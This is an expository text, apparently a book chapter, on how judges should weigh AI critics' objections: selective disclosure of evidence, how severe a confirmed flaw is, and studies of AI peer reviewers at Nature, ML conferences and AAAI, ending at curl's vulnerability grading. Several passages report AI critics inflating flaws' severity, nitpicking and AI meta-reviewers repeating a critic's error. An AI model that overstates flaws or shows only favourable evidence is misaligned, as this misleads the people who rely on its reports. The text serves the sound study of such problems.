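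Suppose a critic measures a program's response time ten times and shows the judge only the slowest result. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the slowest of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A judge who knows that there were ten runs can subtract this and get an estimate of the typical time that varies less than a single random measurement, with a standard deviation 0.59 times as large. But a judge who mistakes the slowest run for a random one will overestimate the typical time by an average of 1.54 standard deviations.

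Exponential variation has a longer upper tail. The spread of the slowest run is then 1.24 standard deviations, and selecting that run makes the evidence worse even for a judge who corrects for the selection. Di Tillio and colleagues found that the dividing line is the Gumbel distribution, for which picking the maximum shifts the result without changing its spread. Response times often have long upper tails, so the harmful case may be the more realistic one here.

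Their results are for measurements on a continuous scale, but a failing test is a yes-or-no result. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that when evidence can take only a limited number of values and the sender can show only a fixed number of items, the correlation between the truth and the audience's response falls to zero as the pool the sender chooses from grows. With a large enough pool, the sender can almost always find the most favourable items, whatever the truth is.

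They also tested the idea on 414 students. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. A sender saw the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, whatever the urn's colour. Both players knew how many balls the sender had.

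When the sender had a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, which matches Bayes' rule. When the sender had picked the A from 50 balls, receivers' average estimate was 0.64. If senders always showed their best ball, the correct estimate would be about 0.50, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws 99.5% of the time.

Part of that gap was reasonable. A minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, apparently because they disliked deceiving people, which made an A more informative than the theory predicts. But receivers still trusted the selected evidence too much, even though they knew the size of the pool. When the pool grew from one ball to 50, they lowered their estimates for messages of equal quality by 17 percentage points, while the best response to the senders' actual behaviour was to lower them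 by 26.

Showing more items can help. When senders could show three balls, their messages were more informative with a pool of ten than with a pool of three. Ten draws often include at least three As if they come from the red urn (90%) but rarely if they come from the yellow one (7%). With 50 draws, the yellow urn yields at least three As 89% of the time, so showing three barely helps distinguish the urns. Several failures are therefore strong evidence against a program only if a critic with the same number of attempts would seldom find that many in a good one.

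### When the judge does not know what the critic had

Judges of AI critiques often don't know how many attempts the critic made or how it chose them. The sceptical rule then fails, because it relies on comparing what the critic showed with what it could have shown, which the judge doesn't know. In the apple example, a buyer who doesn't know whether the seller has counted the apples can't conclude from a missing label that the box is empty.

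Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, as Gao (2022) recounts in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*. In Dye's model, a seller has either one piece of evidence or none, and cannot prove having none. Sellers with good evidence show it, while those with bad evidence stay silent so that buyers cannot distinguish them from sellers with none. For example, suppose quality is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and half of all sellers have proof of theirs. In equilibrium, sellers with proof of a quality below about 41 stay silent, and buyers value a silent seller's product at that threshold. As the share of sellers with proof approaches 100%, the threshold falls towards zero and full disclosure returns.

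Gao extended the analysis to large datasets, where it is easier to check that the submitted data are real than that they are complete. A sender with plenty of data can drop observations until the rest look like a smaller, complete dataset from a more favourable world. For example, a critic with 1,000 test runs, 10 of which failed, could delete 980 successful runs and submit the remaining 20. An honest critic might get the same results from 20 runs of a program that fails half the time. This hurts the honest critic too, because the judge has to allow for the possibility of deletion. In Gao's model, senders can gain more from such imitation when the audience is more uncertain about the amount of data.

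Even a small suspicion of a wide search makes a single failure much weaker evidence. For the program that fails on either 50% or 0.1% of inputs, the likelihood ratio is 500 if the judge is certain that the critic tried one random input. If the judge allows a 1% chance that the critic tried 10,000 inputs and would have shown any failure it found, the ratio drops to 46. With a 10% chance it is 5.5, and with a 50% chance it is 1.5. The ratio drops this quickly because a reliable program almost never fails on a single random input, so a failure from such a program is much more likely to have come from a wide search.

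Rappoport proved that when an audience believes a sender is likely to have more evidence, it responds less favourably to every message the sender could send, whatever the audience's preferences. Senders therefore always prefer to seem to have less evidence. He cites a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who know more about forensic science are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they expect the prosecutor to have more to show. By the same logic, a failing test from an AI agent that can run thousands of experiments overnight deserves more scepticism than the same test from a colleague who spent ten minutes on the code, unless the agent's operator provides a record of what it tried.

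Such a record is easier to keep for software than for a salesman, because the system that runs the critic's tests can log every attempt automatically. Such a log comes close to the verifiable statement that Milgrom's result requires, as long as the judge can rule out earlier sessions whose logs nobody submitted. A random sample of inputs would avoid the selection altogether. An opponent with access to the same work could supply some of the missing evidence, but does not guarantee a balanced picture. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, describe a population in which one fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows the same number of 4s, an audience that averages what it sees arrives at 6.5, although every observation is true.

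## Why does severity not follow from the existence of a flaw?

A judge who has confirmed a real flaw, and knows how the critic searched for it, still has to decide how severe it is. Severity depends on five things, and a failing test or a quoted passage usually shows none of them.

| Part of severity | What the judge needs to know |
|---|---|
| How often people meet the flaw | Records of how people use the work, or a forecast |
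| How much harm it does each time | Who relies on the result, and whether anyone catches the error first |
| Whether the main claim depends on the flawed part | How the parts of the work fit together, and what other work builds on it |
| How easily someone can repair it | A working repair, or enough expertise to see one |
| What the field accepts as normal | How comparable works look, and how experts have treated similar flaws |

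These parts can support different responses to a flaw. For instance, if a flaw is easy to repair, that is a reason not to reject the work, but also a reason to repair it today.

### Two bugs and a million calls

Usage figures can show how the bill-splitting function's two real bugs, the lost cent on refunds and the overcharge on yen bills, differ in severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant app calls the function 1,000,000 times a year. Refunds that lose a cent make up 0.1% of the calls, and 1,000-yen bills make up 0.5%. The function charges 100,000 yen for each of those bills, an overcharge of 99,000 yen. At 150 yen to the dollar, the losses are as follows.

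| | Refunds that lose a cent | Bills in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a year | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss per call | 1 cent | 99,000 yen (660 dollars) |
| Loss per year | 10 dollars | 495 million yen (3.3 million dollars) |

The yen bug costs 330,000 times as much as the lost cents on refunds. It occurs five times as often, and each call does 66,000 times as much harm. Even one yen bill a year would cost 66 times as much as all the refunds together. But if none of the app's customers pay in yen, that bug costs nothing and the lost cents are the worse problem. So the judge should find out whether anyone pays in yen before asking how many people do.

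The table also omits how people respond to errors. A diner who sees a charge of 100,000 yen for a 1,000-yen lunch will complain and get the money back, whereas a missing cent may go unnoticed for years. This hardly matters here, because even if restaurants reversed 99.99% of the overcharges, the remaining 330 dollars would exceed the 10 dollars lost on refunds. If the two totals were closer, the ranking could depend on how carefully customers read their receipts.

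The ranking can reverse if the rules or the purpose of the code change. Suppose the law requires refunds to add up exactly, and the app's owner pays a fine for each one that does not. The refund bug then costs more than the other bug once the fine exceeds about 3,300 dollars per refund.

Or suppose an auditor uses the function to check whether another company, whose own software works correctly, paid its customers the right refunds. The auditor runs it on a million records with the same mix of calls and ignores the results for ordinary bills. The code and the failing tests are the same as before. The yen bug does no harm here because nobody pays the yen amounts this run produces, but the refund bug leads the auditor to accuse the company of 1,000 errors it never made.

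### Does the conclusion depend on the flawed step?

To assess the severity of a flaw in a proof or a scientific argument, a judge mainly needs to know whether the conclusion depends on the flawed step. Money is a poor measure of severity in these cases. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) distinguished local counterexamples, which refute a step in the proof, from global counterexamples, which refute the theorem, though a single case can be both.

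His article, which later became the first chapter of a book, is a dialogue between a teacher and some students about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. Euler had noticed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811:

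1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The flat network has one face fewer, so V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total still stays the same. The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, as required.

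A student attacks the third step by removing a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube. This removes one face but no edges or corners, so the total falls from 1 to 0. The counterexample is only local, meaning that the step is wrong as the teacher stated it but the formula still holds for the cube.

Another student proposes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4, not the 2 that the formula predicts. The counterexample is global because the formula itself fails. It also refutes the first step of the proof, because the surface will not stretch flat with one face removed.

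Ranking these two flaws by how many cases they affect would put them in the wrong order. According to the first student, the third step fails for every polyhedron except the tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. That failure is much more common than the rare case of the hollow cube, but only the hollow cube refutes the theorem.

It is also hard to tell how easily someone could repair the third step. The teacher first adds one word, so that the rule covers only boundary triangles. The student then removes boundary triangles in an order that leaves two separate triangles after the eighth removal, and the total rises to 2. The teacher then claims only that some suitable order exists, which is true but takes a further proof to show. Even Euler misjudged a repair. Lakatos notes that Euler abandoned a proof of his own because he saw the problem but not the solution, and that the Swiss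 mathematician Simon Lhuilier later fixed it with what he called a "trifling observation".

The hollow cube does not have to be fatal to the formula either. One student refuses to call it a polyhedron, arguing that it is really two surfaces, one inside the other. Whether that reply is reasonable depends on what the formula is for. Lhuilier found the example by looking at minerals in which one crystal encloses another, so anyone classifying crystals has to deal with it. Topologists study which properties of a surface survive stretching. According to Lakatos, a definition that excludes the hollow cube suits them well, because they care about polyhedra only as a tool for studying surfaces.

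According to the philosopher Gregory Currie, when a counterexample refutes a theorem without refuting any stated premise of its proof, the proof must rely on a hidden premise. Mathematicians then add that premise to the theorem as a condition, which narrows the theorem by excluding the counterexample. The severity of the original flaw depends on whether the narrower theorem still covers the cases people need.

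The philosopher John Pollock drew a similar distinction for reasoning in general. Suppose you believe that a wall is red because it looks red. If a friend who painted the wall tells you it is white, you have a rebutting reason, which supports the opposite conclusion. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an undercutting reason. The wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives you much reason to believe that it is.

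A global counterexample rebuts a theorem by showing that it is false, while a purely local one undercuts its proof by showing that a step fails. How much a failed proof weakens the case for the theorem depends on what other reasons there are to believe it. Euler had checked his formula on many kinds of polyhedra, so people still had some reason to believe it when a proof failed. Similarly, a judge who traces a failing test to a bad mock has undercut the critique, but the code may still be faulty.

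### One wrong sign

Severity inflation, which is presenting a real flaw as more serious than it is, can make a judge suspicious of every small objection. The judge may then make the opposite error and dismiss a serious flaw as a nitpick, a true objection too small to affect the verdict.

A single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts, even though such an error looks like a typing mistake. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used.

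Other proofs still work after a wrong sign is corrected. Suppose a proof needs to show that a total error is below 1, and the error has two parts, each at most 0.3 in size. The author adds the parts but should have subtracted one from the other. The total is at most 0.6 in size either way, so the author can correct the sign without changing the rest of the proof.

Suppose a proof needs two terms of 0.3 to cancel exactly. The author subtracts one from the other and gets 0, but should have added them to get 0.6, so the proof fails. A critic could quote a line with a wrong sign from either proof, and the judge would have to read on to see whether the error breaks the proof.

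The sign error removed the support for the theorems in the three manuscripts without showing that the theorems were false, which Pollock calls an undercutting defeater. This was enough for the manuscripts to fail because the proof is usually the only reason a paper gives to believe it has solved an open problem.

A judge also needs to know what else depends on a flawed result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes another manuscript from the same release, about equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication. It argues over 62 pages that no algorithm can always tell whether such an equation has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other new results from the release, so a fatal mistake in either would leave this one without a proof as well, and a judge who saw only the mistaken line could not know that.

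OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts without withdrawing them. The changes that Retraction Watch lists range from repaired proofs and corrected statements to one outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics, though someone from outside the field might see 14 faulty manuscripts as a sign of carelessness.

What a field considers normal can change. The doubts that Lakatos gives his students about Cauchy's proof did not occur to many excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians. One of them, Ernest de Jonquières, wrote in 1890 that the proof should have ended all indecision in 1811, but a modern referee would ask for more.

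A norm can also be bad. If every laboratory in a field uses samples too small to support its conclusions, it would be unfair to single out one paper for doing so, but the flaw being common doesn't make that paper's conclusion more reliable. Knowing the norm helps an editor choosing between submissions much more than a patient deciding whether to take the drug being studied.

### Can a critic prove severity too?

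A critic can often support a claim about severity with evidence, like any other claim. The critic of the restaurant app could attach last year's log, which shows 5,000 bills in yen, and the judge could redo the multiplication in a minute. The critic could also supply a repair for the judge to test.

For some proofs, a critic can also check which results depend on a flawed step. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, lets a user replace the proof of one lemma with a placeholder and see which theorems then rely on the placeholder. A critic who provides this kind of evidence deserves more trust about severity than one who only labels a bug "critical".

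But the judge has to decide whether the new evidence is relevant. Last year's log is a poor guide for a company that will open its first hundred restaurants in Japan next month. Even a complete and accurate log could mislead the auditor, who does not care what diners pay. The critic might respond by producing the auditor's contract, which specifies that the job is to check refunds. The chain of evidence ends there, because the contract records what the auditor and the client decided they want from the work. The critic could not have discovered that by running more tests on the code.

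When a contract, law or specification clearly states how much a harm matters, severity can be almost as easy to check as a crash. It is harder to check when someone has to compare different kinds of harm. Suppose a team has time to fix only one of two bugs before a release. One will delay 10,000 refunds by a day, and the other will show one customer's medical bill to a stranger. The critic can prove both numbers, but can't look in a log to find out how many delayed refunds are as bad as one loss of privacy.

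Severity is also harder to judge when a work has many users with different purposes. For example, a paper might present a blood test that detects a disease in 95% of affected adults but only half of affected children. A critic can prove the figure for children from the paper's own data. A children's hospital should reject the test, but a clinic that treats only adults can ignore the objection. If the paper never says whom the test is for, the judge has to decide which readers to consider, which is one reason experts disagree about how much a flaw matters.

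Authors can abuse this freedom by changing the purpose after they hear the objection. In Lakatos's dialogue, the student who excluded the hollow cube narrows his definition again to exclude two tetrahedra joined along an edge, for which V − E + F is 3. A classmate asks sarcastically why he doesn't define a polyhedron as anything for which the total is 2. That definition would rule out every counterexample, but the formula would no longer give any information about solids. A judge should therefore give more weight to a purpose the author stated before the critique.

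What remains to be judged can still be much less than the whole work. OpenAI's release also included a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues report that there is also a Lean version, which states the theorem in nine lines, using the standard library's definition of the function. A reader who trusts Lean only has to decide whether those nine lines state the theorem they wanted, rather than search 199 pages for a wrong sign.

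## How well do AI critics judge severity in scientific papers?

Few scientific papers come with a contract or a usage log that would show how much a flaw matters, so researchers test an AI critic's judgments of severity by comparing them with the opinions of people who know the field.

### Ratings by 45 scientists

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 critiques of 82 papers. The papers ranged from particle physics to neurology, and all had appeared in Nature or one of its sister journals, 73 of them in Nature Communications. The researchers split the published referee reports into individual critiques, then gave the pre-review manuscripts to three AI critics built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI critic could read the supplementary files, run the authors' code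 and search the web, except for the publishers' sites.

The scientists rated each critique in up to three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if they had any doubt. If the critique passed, they graded its significance. They gave it a 2 if it would help improve the paper, a 1 if it was worth keeping but of little direct help, such as pointing out a typo, and a 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. For critiques with a 1 or a 2, they also decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Each scientist then named the best and the worst of the paper's human referees.

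| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance of correct critiques (0 to 2) | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| Worst human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |

The AI critics were wrong more often than the best referee, but their correct critiques got higher grades for significance. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's critiques of a paper were correct, got the top grade for significance and had enough evidence, compared with 48.2% of the best referee's. The other two AI critics did about as well as the best referee on this measure.

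The instructions probably explain part of the AI critics' advantage. Their prompt asked for at most five significant flaws, with the most significant first. Human referees had no such limit and made 8.8 critiques per report on average, compared with 4.2 for the AI critics. A referee who ends a report with a list of typos lowers their average grade without making the report worse. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter bar for the AI critics. They averaged the results by paper so that long reports would not dominate, but this doesn't remove the effect of asking only the AI critics to select their most significant points. In total, the scientists gave the top grade to the best referees' critiques 570 times and to GPT-5.2's 260 times, on almost the same set of papers.

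About a quarter of the AI critiques raised points that the human referees had not mentioned. These critiques were correct about as often as the rest (82% against 84%), but a smaller share of the correct ones got the top grade for importance (58% against 64%).

A grade for significance is also an imperfect measure of severity. It reflects whether a critique addresses something important and helps the authors. A critic could call a moderate weakness fatal and still earn a 2, because the weakness is still worth fixing. The scientists' written comments are better evidence of whether the critics gave each flaw the right weight.

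### Correct critiques with too much weight

Kim and colleagues found 392 comments that named a specific strength or weakness of the AI reviews, and 260 of these were about weaknesses. The largest group of weaknesses (54 comments) was objections to things that researchers in the field accept as normal. The next largest (46 comments) was demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In another 37 cases, the critic complained that something was missing when the paper contained it.

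The first two groups, which make up 38% of the weaknesses, are mostly about severity. The scientists usually agreed with the facts in these critiques but objected to the weight the critic gave them. Comments were optional, and the researchers sorted only those about AI reviews, so the numbers don't show how often AI critics misjudge severity or whether human referees do so less often.

One of the papers came from LHCb, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The physicists had measured an asymmetry by fitting a curve to their data, using simulations to fix some of the numbers that determine the curve's shape. GPT-5.2 quoted the passage and objected that the paper included neither these numbers nor the full statistical model, so outsiders could not reproduce the result. The expert confirmed that the information was missing but called the comment "irrelevant" for this paper,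 explaining that CERN keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to publish it except in special cases, such as when theorists need the data.

A judge who checked GPT-5.2's quotation would have found it in the paper and seen that the missing numbers were not listed. To dismiss the objection, the judge had to know how particle physicists publish. Kim and colleagues note that the same request would have been legitimate in some other fields. Outside readers still can't reproduce this measurement, whatever the custom at CERN.

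A similar dispute arose over an ecology paper that modelled how biodiversity responds to farm yields and projected losses of up to 89% of species. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the factors behind these projections explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data, depending on the model. The expert replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and called 36% impressive. Both may well be right, because a model can be unusually good for its field and still too weak to support a precise forecast. The expert did not mention the models that explained only 5%.

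In other cases, the expert questioned the critique's usefulness. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a neuroscience paper for using maps of gene activity in healthy brains to explain abnormalities in patients. The expert considered this accurate but "non-constructive", since the authors could not realistically fix the problem. No comparable maps of patients' brains exist, so they could do little except mention the limitation. For a reader deciding whether to believe the paper, however, a flaw that nobody can fix may be worse than one that is easy to fix.

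Some critiques were too harsh because the critic had misread the claim. A paper on bacterial communities reported that its results fell on a "universal" line, and GPT-5.2 objected that the authors had not shown this for other species or conditions. The expert said that people who model bacteria would not take "universal" to mean a universal law, but agreed that the paper should state its limits more clearly and called the critique "harsh, but correct."

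### A crash on a singular matrix

Kim and colleagues illustrate the format of the AI critiques with one that includes a reproducible crash. It concerns a method for simulating the motion of molecules. The method keeps a collection of quantum states for molecular shapes it has already calculated, adds to this collection as the simulation proceeds, and repeatedly solves the equation

Hv = λSv

Here H contains the energies, S describes how much the stored states overlap, and the solver computes the numbers λ and the vectors v. For two states with an overlap of s, S is the matrix with rows (1, s) and (s, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 + s and 1 − s. If the two states are identical, s is 1 and the second eigenvalue is zero, so S is singular. The usual solver then stops with an error, because it requires every eigenvalue of S to be positive. If s is only slightly below 1, the solver may still run,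 but the calculation in effect divides by the tiny number 1 − s, which can magnify small errors.

The AI critic noticed that the authors' code passes S to a standard SciPy solver without checking for this problem. It reported that the code crashed on a singular matrix, and quoted a warning about such errors from SciPy's documentation. It called the missing safeguard "a material reproducibility risk, not a minor implementation detail."

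A judge can repeat the crash in a minute, but it shows only what happens once S is singular, and the simulations in the paper may never have come close to that point. The critic did give a reason to expect trouble, since a growing collection is more likely to contain two nearly identical states. It also asked the authors to report how close S came to being singular in their own runs. A judge could learn much more about severity from that measurement than from the crash, which would happen whether or not the published runs were affected. If the smallest eigenvalue stayed well above zero, the published results are safe from this problem and the missing check matters mainly to future users. If it came close to zero in the runs behind the main results, those results may be wrong.

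### How often experts agree

A second scientist rated the critiques of 27 of the 82 papers, so 908 critiques had two expert ratings. The two experts agreed on whether a critique was correct in 85.8% of cases. Of the 743 critiques that both considered correct, they gave the same significance grade to only 59.9%.

Part of this difference comes from the number of possible answers. Two people who guess at random agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. The 59.9% also treats a 1 against a 2 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 against a 2. Kim and colleagues therefore also report a measure called Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance:

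AC1 = (p − e) / (1 − e)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score is 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance. Even after correcting for chance, experts agree much less about how important a critique is than about whether it is correct.

Cohen's kappa, an older measure that has the same formula as AC1 but estimates chance agreement differently, is almost the same for correctness (0.28) and significance (0.31). The experts called about 89% of the critiques correct. Two people who each gave that answer at random 89% of the time would agree in 80% of cases, and kappa counts all of that as chance agreement. AC1 estimates chance agreement at only about 20%. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because kappa can be very low when one answer dominates, even if the raters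 rarely disagree.

Kappa still points to a real weakness in the ratings. The percentages imply that both experts accepted 743 of the 908 critiques and both rejected 36, while they disagreed on the other 129. So of the 165 critiques that at least one expert rejected, both rejected only 22%. Most of their agreement about correctness comes from critiques that both accepted. The instruction to reject a critique at the slightest doubt may explain many of the disagreements, since one expert may notice a small inaccuracy that the other misses or forgives.

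The experts agreed on significance about as often for AI critiques (59.3%) as for human ones (60.2%), so the difficulty applies to both. This disagreement limits what we can learn about AI critics from a single expert's grades. A critic that disagrees with one expert about significance in 40% of cases is doing as well as a second expert would.

Three newer AI models came close to that level. Kim and colleagues had them rate the same 908 critiques, a task they call meta-reviewing, and the models matched the first expert's grade for significance in 54% to 57% of cases. But the models agreed with one another on significance (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88) far more than they agreed with the experts (0.43 to 0.55). The same grade from three models is therefore much weaker evidence than the same grade from three independent judges.

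A critic and an AI meta-reviewer can also make the same mistake. In one battery paper, the Coulombic efficiency (the charge a battery returns divided by the charge put in) exceeded 100%. GPT-5.2 objected that the authors treated this as a sign of good performance without properly reporting the uncertainty. The meta-reviewer, GPT-5.4, rated the critique significant because the efficiency was one of the paper's main results. Both experts gave it the lowest grade, because battery researchers know that values slightly above 100% are a measurement artefact.

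AI meta-reviewers may also be too generous overall. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from 78 of the papers, in which an AI meta-reviewer grades new reviews. It gave full marks on all three questions to 88.9% of GPT-5.2's critiques, whereas human experts had given full marks to 60.0% of an earlier set. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have improved that much between the two sets.

### Decisive objections to accepted papers

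All the papers in the Nature study were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI critics raise more serious objections to worse papers. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) compared reviews of 24 accepted and 24 rejected papers on AI safety and alignment from three large machine learning conferences. Jin ran four publicly available review systems on the papers in six combinations of system and language model, three times each.

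A language model then split the reviews into separate critiques and labelled the severity of each. It also marked a critique as decisive if the review gave it as a reason to reject the paper. Jin used the area chair as the standard for comparison. The area chair is a senior researcher who reads the referees' reports and the authors' replies before recommending a decision. If the chair accepted a paper, Jin assumed that none of its flaws was decisive.

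The false decisive rate is the share of all critiques of accepted papers that carry the decisive label. Jin did not count a label as false if it matched a flaw that the authors had resolved in discussion with the referees but had not yet fixed in the version the AI critic read. The table compares this rate with the share of critiques of rejected papers that carry the decisive label.

| System and model | Marked decisive, accepted papers | Marked decisive, rejected papers |
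|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Claude Opus | 49% | 52% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 34% |
| Repeated reflection, Claude Opus | 36% | 37% |
| Repeated reflection, GPT-4o | 55% | 60% |
| Step-by-step review, Claude Opus | 37% | 40% |
| Team of agents, GPT-4o | 10% | 21% |

With Claude Opus, the single-prompt system marked 52% of its critiques of bad papers and 49% of its critiques of good papers as decisive, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If a judge initially considers acceptance and rejection equally likely, seeing a randomly chosen critique marked decisive should raise the probability of rejection from 50% to about 51.5%. For the team of agents, the ratio is 2.1 and the probability rises to 68%.

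The single-prompt system with Claude Opus was the best at finding serious flaws. On rejected papers, it found 68% of the flaws that the area chair had treated as decisive, while the team of agents found only 31%. A judge who could work out severity independently would get more from the single-prompt system, although its own severity labels are nearly worthless.

A low overall rate can also hide inflated severity ratings among the first critiques in a long list. Readers often look only at those, so Jin repeated the calculation for the three most severe critiques of each accepted paper. The rate rose from 10% to 28% for the team of agents, and from 49% to 91% for the single prompt with Claude Opus. Some increase is inevitable, because the most severe critiques are the most likely to be decisive. But with the single prompt, the top three critiques of an accepted paper would typically all have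 been presented as reasons for rejection.

An AI critic can inflate a flaw's severity through its wording. In one example, a human referee wrote that an accepted paper's main metric "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate flaw that the authors later resolved. The single-prompt system with Claude Opus objected that the estimator "does not approximate the theoretical quantity it claims to measure", which counted as fatal. The referee said the authors had not shown that their method worked (an undercutting reason, in Pollock's terms), while the critic asserted that it did not work (a rebutting reason).

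### How far to trust the false decisive rate

An area chair's decision is an unreliable standard for severity. Accepted papers can contain fatal flaws that nobody noticed, and Jin acknowledges that these papers have no decisive flaws only "by construction". Kim and colleagues recount two experiments at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A different area chair might therefore have agreed with some of the decisive labels that were counted as false.

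Noise in the decisions could make a good critic's two rates look more similar than they should, but it is very unlikely to make them almost equal unless the decisions had very little to do with quality. Jin chose papers with clear decisions and stated reasons, which makes that less likely. The AI critics also read the final, improved version of each accepted paper but usually the original submission of each rejected one, which should have widened the difference between the rates.

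The severity labels may also be unreliable, because only the team of agents produced something close to its own. For the other three systems, a model inferred severity from headings, scores and the strength of the language. The single-prompt system lists some of its critiques under "potential reasons for rejection", and the model treated this heading as a sign that a critique was decisive. A system that fills in such a section for every paper will seem to raise decisive objections to all of them, even if the section only lists each paper's weakest points. The heading can't fully explain the high rates, though, since the same system had much lower rates with GPT-4o.

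Jin advises treating the exact rates as approximate. With 24 accepted papers, the 49% could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 61%. Other fields may also have different norms, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The comparison between accepted and rejected papers is more reliable than any single rate because the same model labelled both groups the same way.

### An AI review for every paper at a conference

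The AAAI conference, one of the largest in AI research, tried AI reviewing on all 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5 in several stages to check each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and importance. In addition to its human reviews, every paper received one clearly labelled AI review, which contained no score or recommendation.

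The organisers then asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to rate individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with a list of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, the largest difference in their favour. But respondents also considered AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22 points.

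These differences reflect opinions, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, and they may judge a review of their own paper differently from a committee member. Some of the overall difference could therefore come from who answered. Biswas and colleagues analysed authors and committee members separately and found larger differences among authors.

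In written comments, the most common complaint specific to the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, importance and impact poorly. Other frequent complaints were nitpicking and excessive length. One author, who otherwise praised the review, wrote that it sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

In the Nature study, by contrast, the AI critics nitpicked less than the best human referees. The scientists gave the lowest grade for significance to 7% to 9% of the AI critics' correct critiques, compared with 16% of the best referees'. The difference in instructions is a plausible reason, since the Nature critics could report only five flaws, while the AAAI system produced a detailed list of weaknesses in everything from the argument to the presentation. If so, limiting the number of flaws a critic can report may remove many nitpicks.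 Such a limit would not have helped with the CERN paper, because GPT-5.2 made that objection despite being told to report only significant flaws.

Biswas and colleagues also tested their system on published papers into which a language model had inserted errors. The final reviews identified 76% of the errors in correctness, such as faulty equations, but only 45% of those about a paper's importance and its relation to earlier work. The stage that looked specifically for the second kind had found 53%, but the system left some out when it combined its findings into one review.

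## What happens when every reported flaw comes with a reproducer?

Maintainers of widely used software have to judge the severity of AI critiques every week, and some publish their verdicts. One detailed record comes from curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Other programs can use its code through a library called libcurl. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

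### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. curl's policy lists many kinds of bug that the maintainers will fix but do not treat as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks, transfers that never end, and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. Such a server can already do similar damage by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. The policy also excludes most problems that appear only when a program uses libcurl in a way the documentation warns against.

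The curl maintainers grade vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and don't use numerical scores such as CVSS. Low means the problem is very hard or unlikely to trigger. Anything less serious is "just a bug". Stenberg acknowledges that they grade without knowing how people use curl. A user who depends on the affected feature might therefore rate the same problem differently.

Even a low-severity vulnerability, unlike an ordinary bug, gets its own security advisory and a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue that security teams follow. Because curl has billions of installations, each new entry makes many of those teams check their systems and install updates. Stenberg considers this a good reason not to issue a CVE for a problem that will never hurt anyone.

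Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled most low- and medium-severity reports in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) invites outsiders to comment on each report before the maintainers grade it, and to dispute the grade afterwards.

### Forty-five reports in one email

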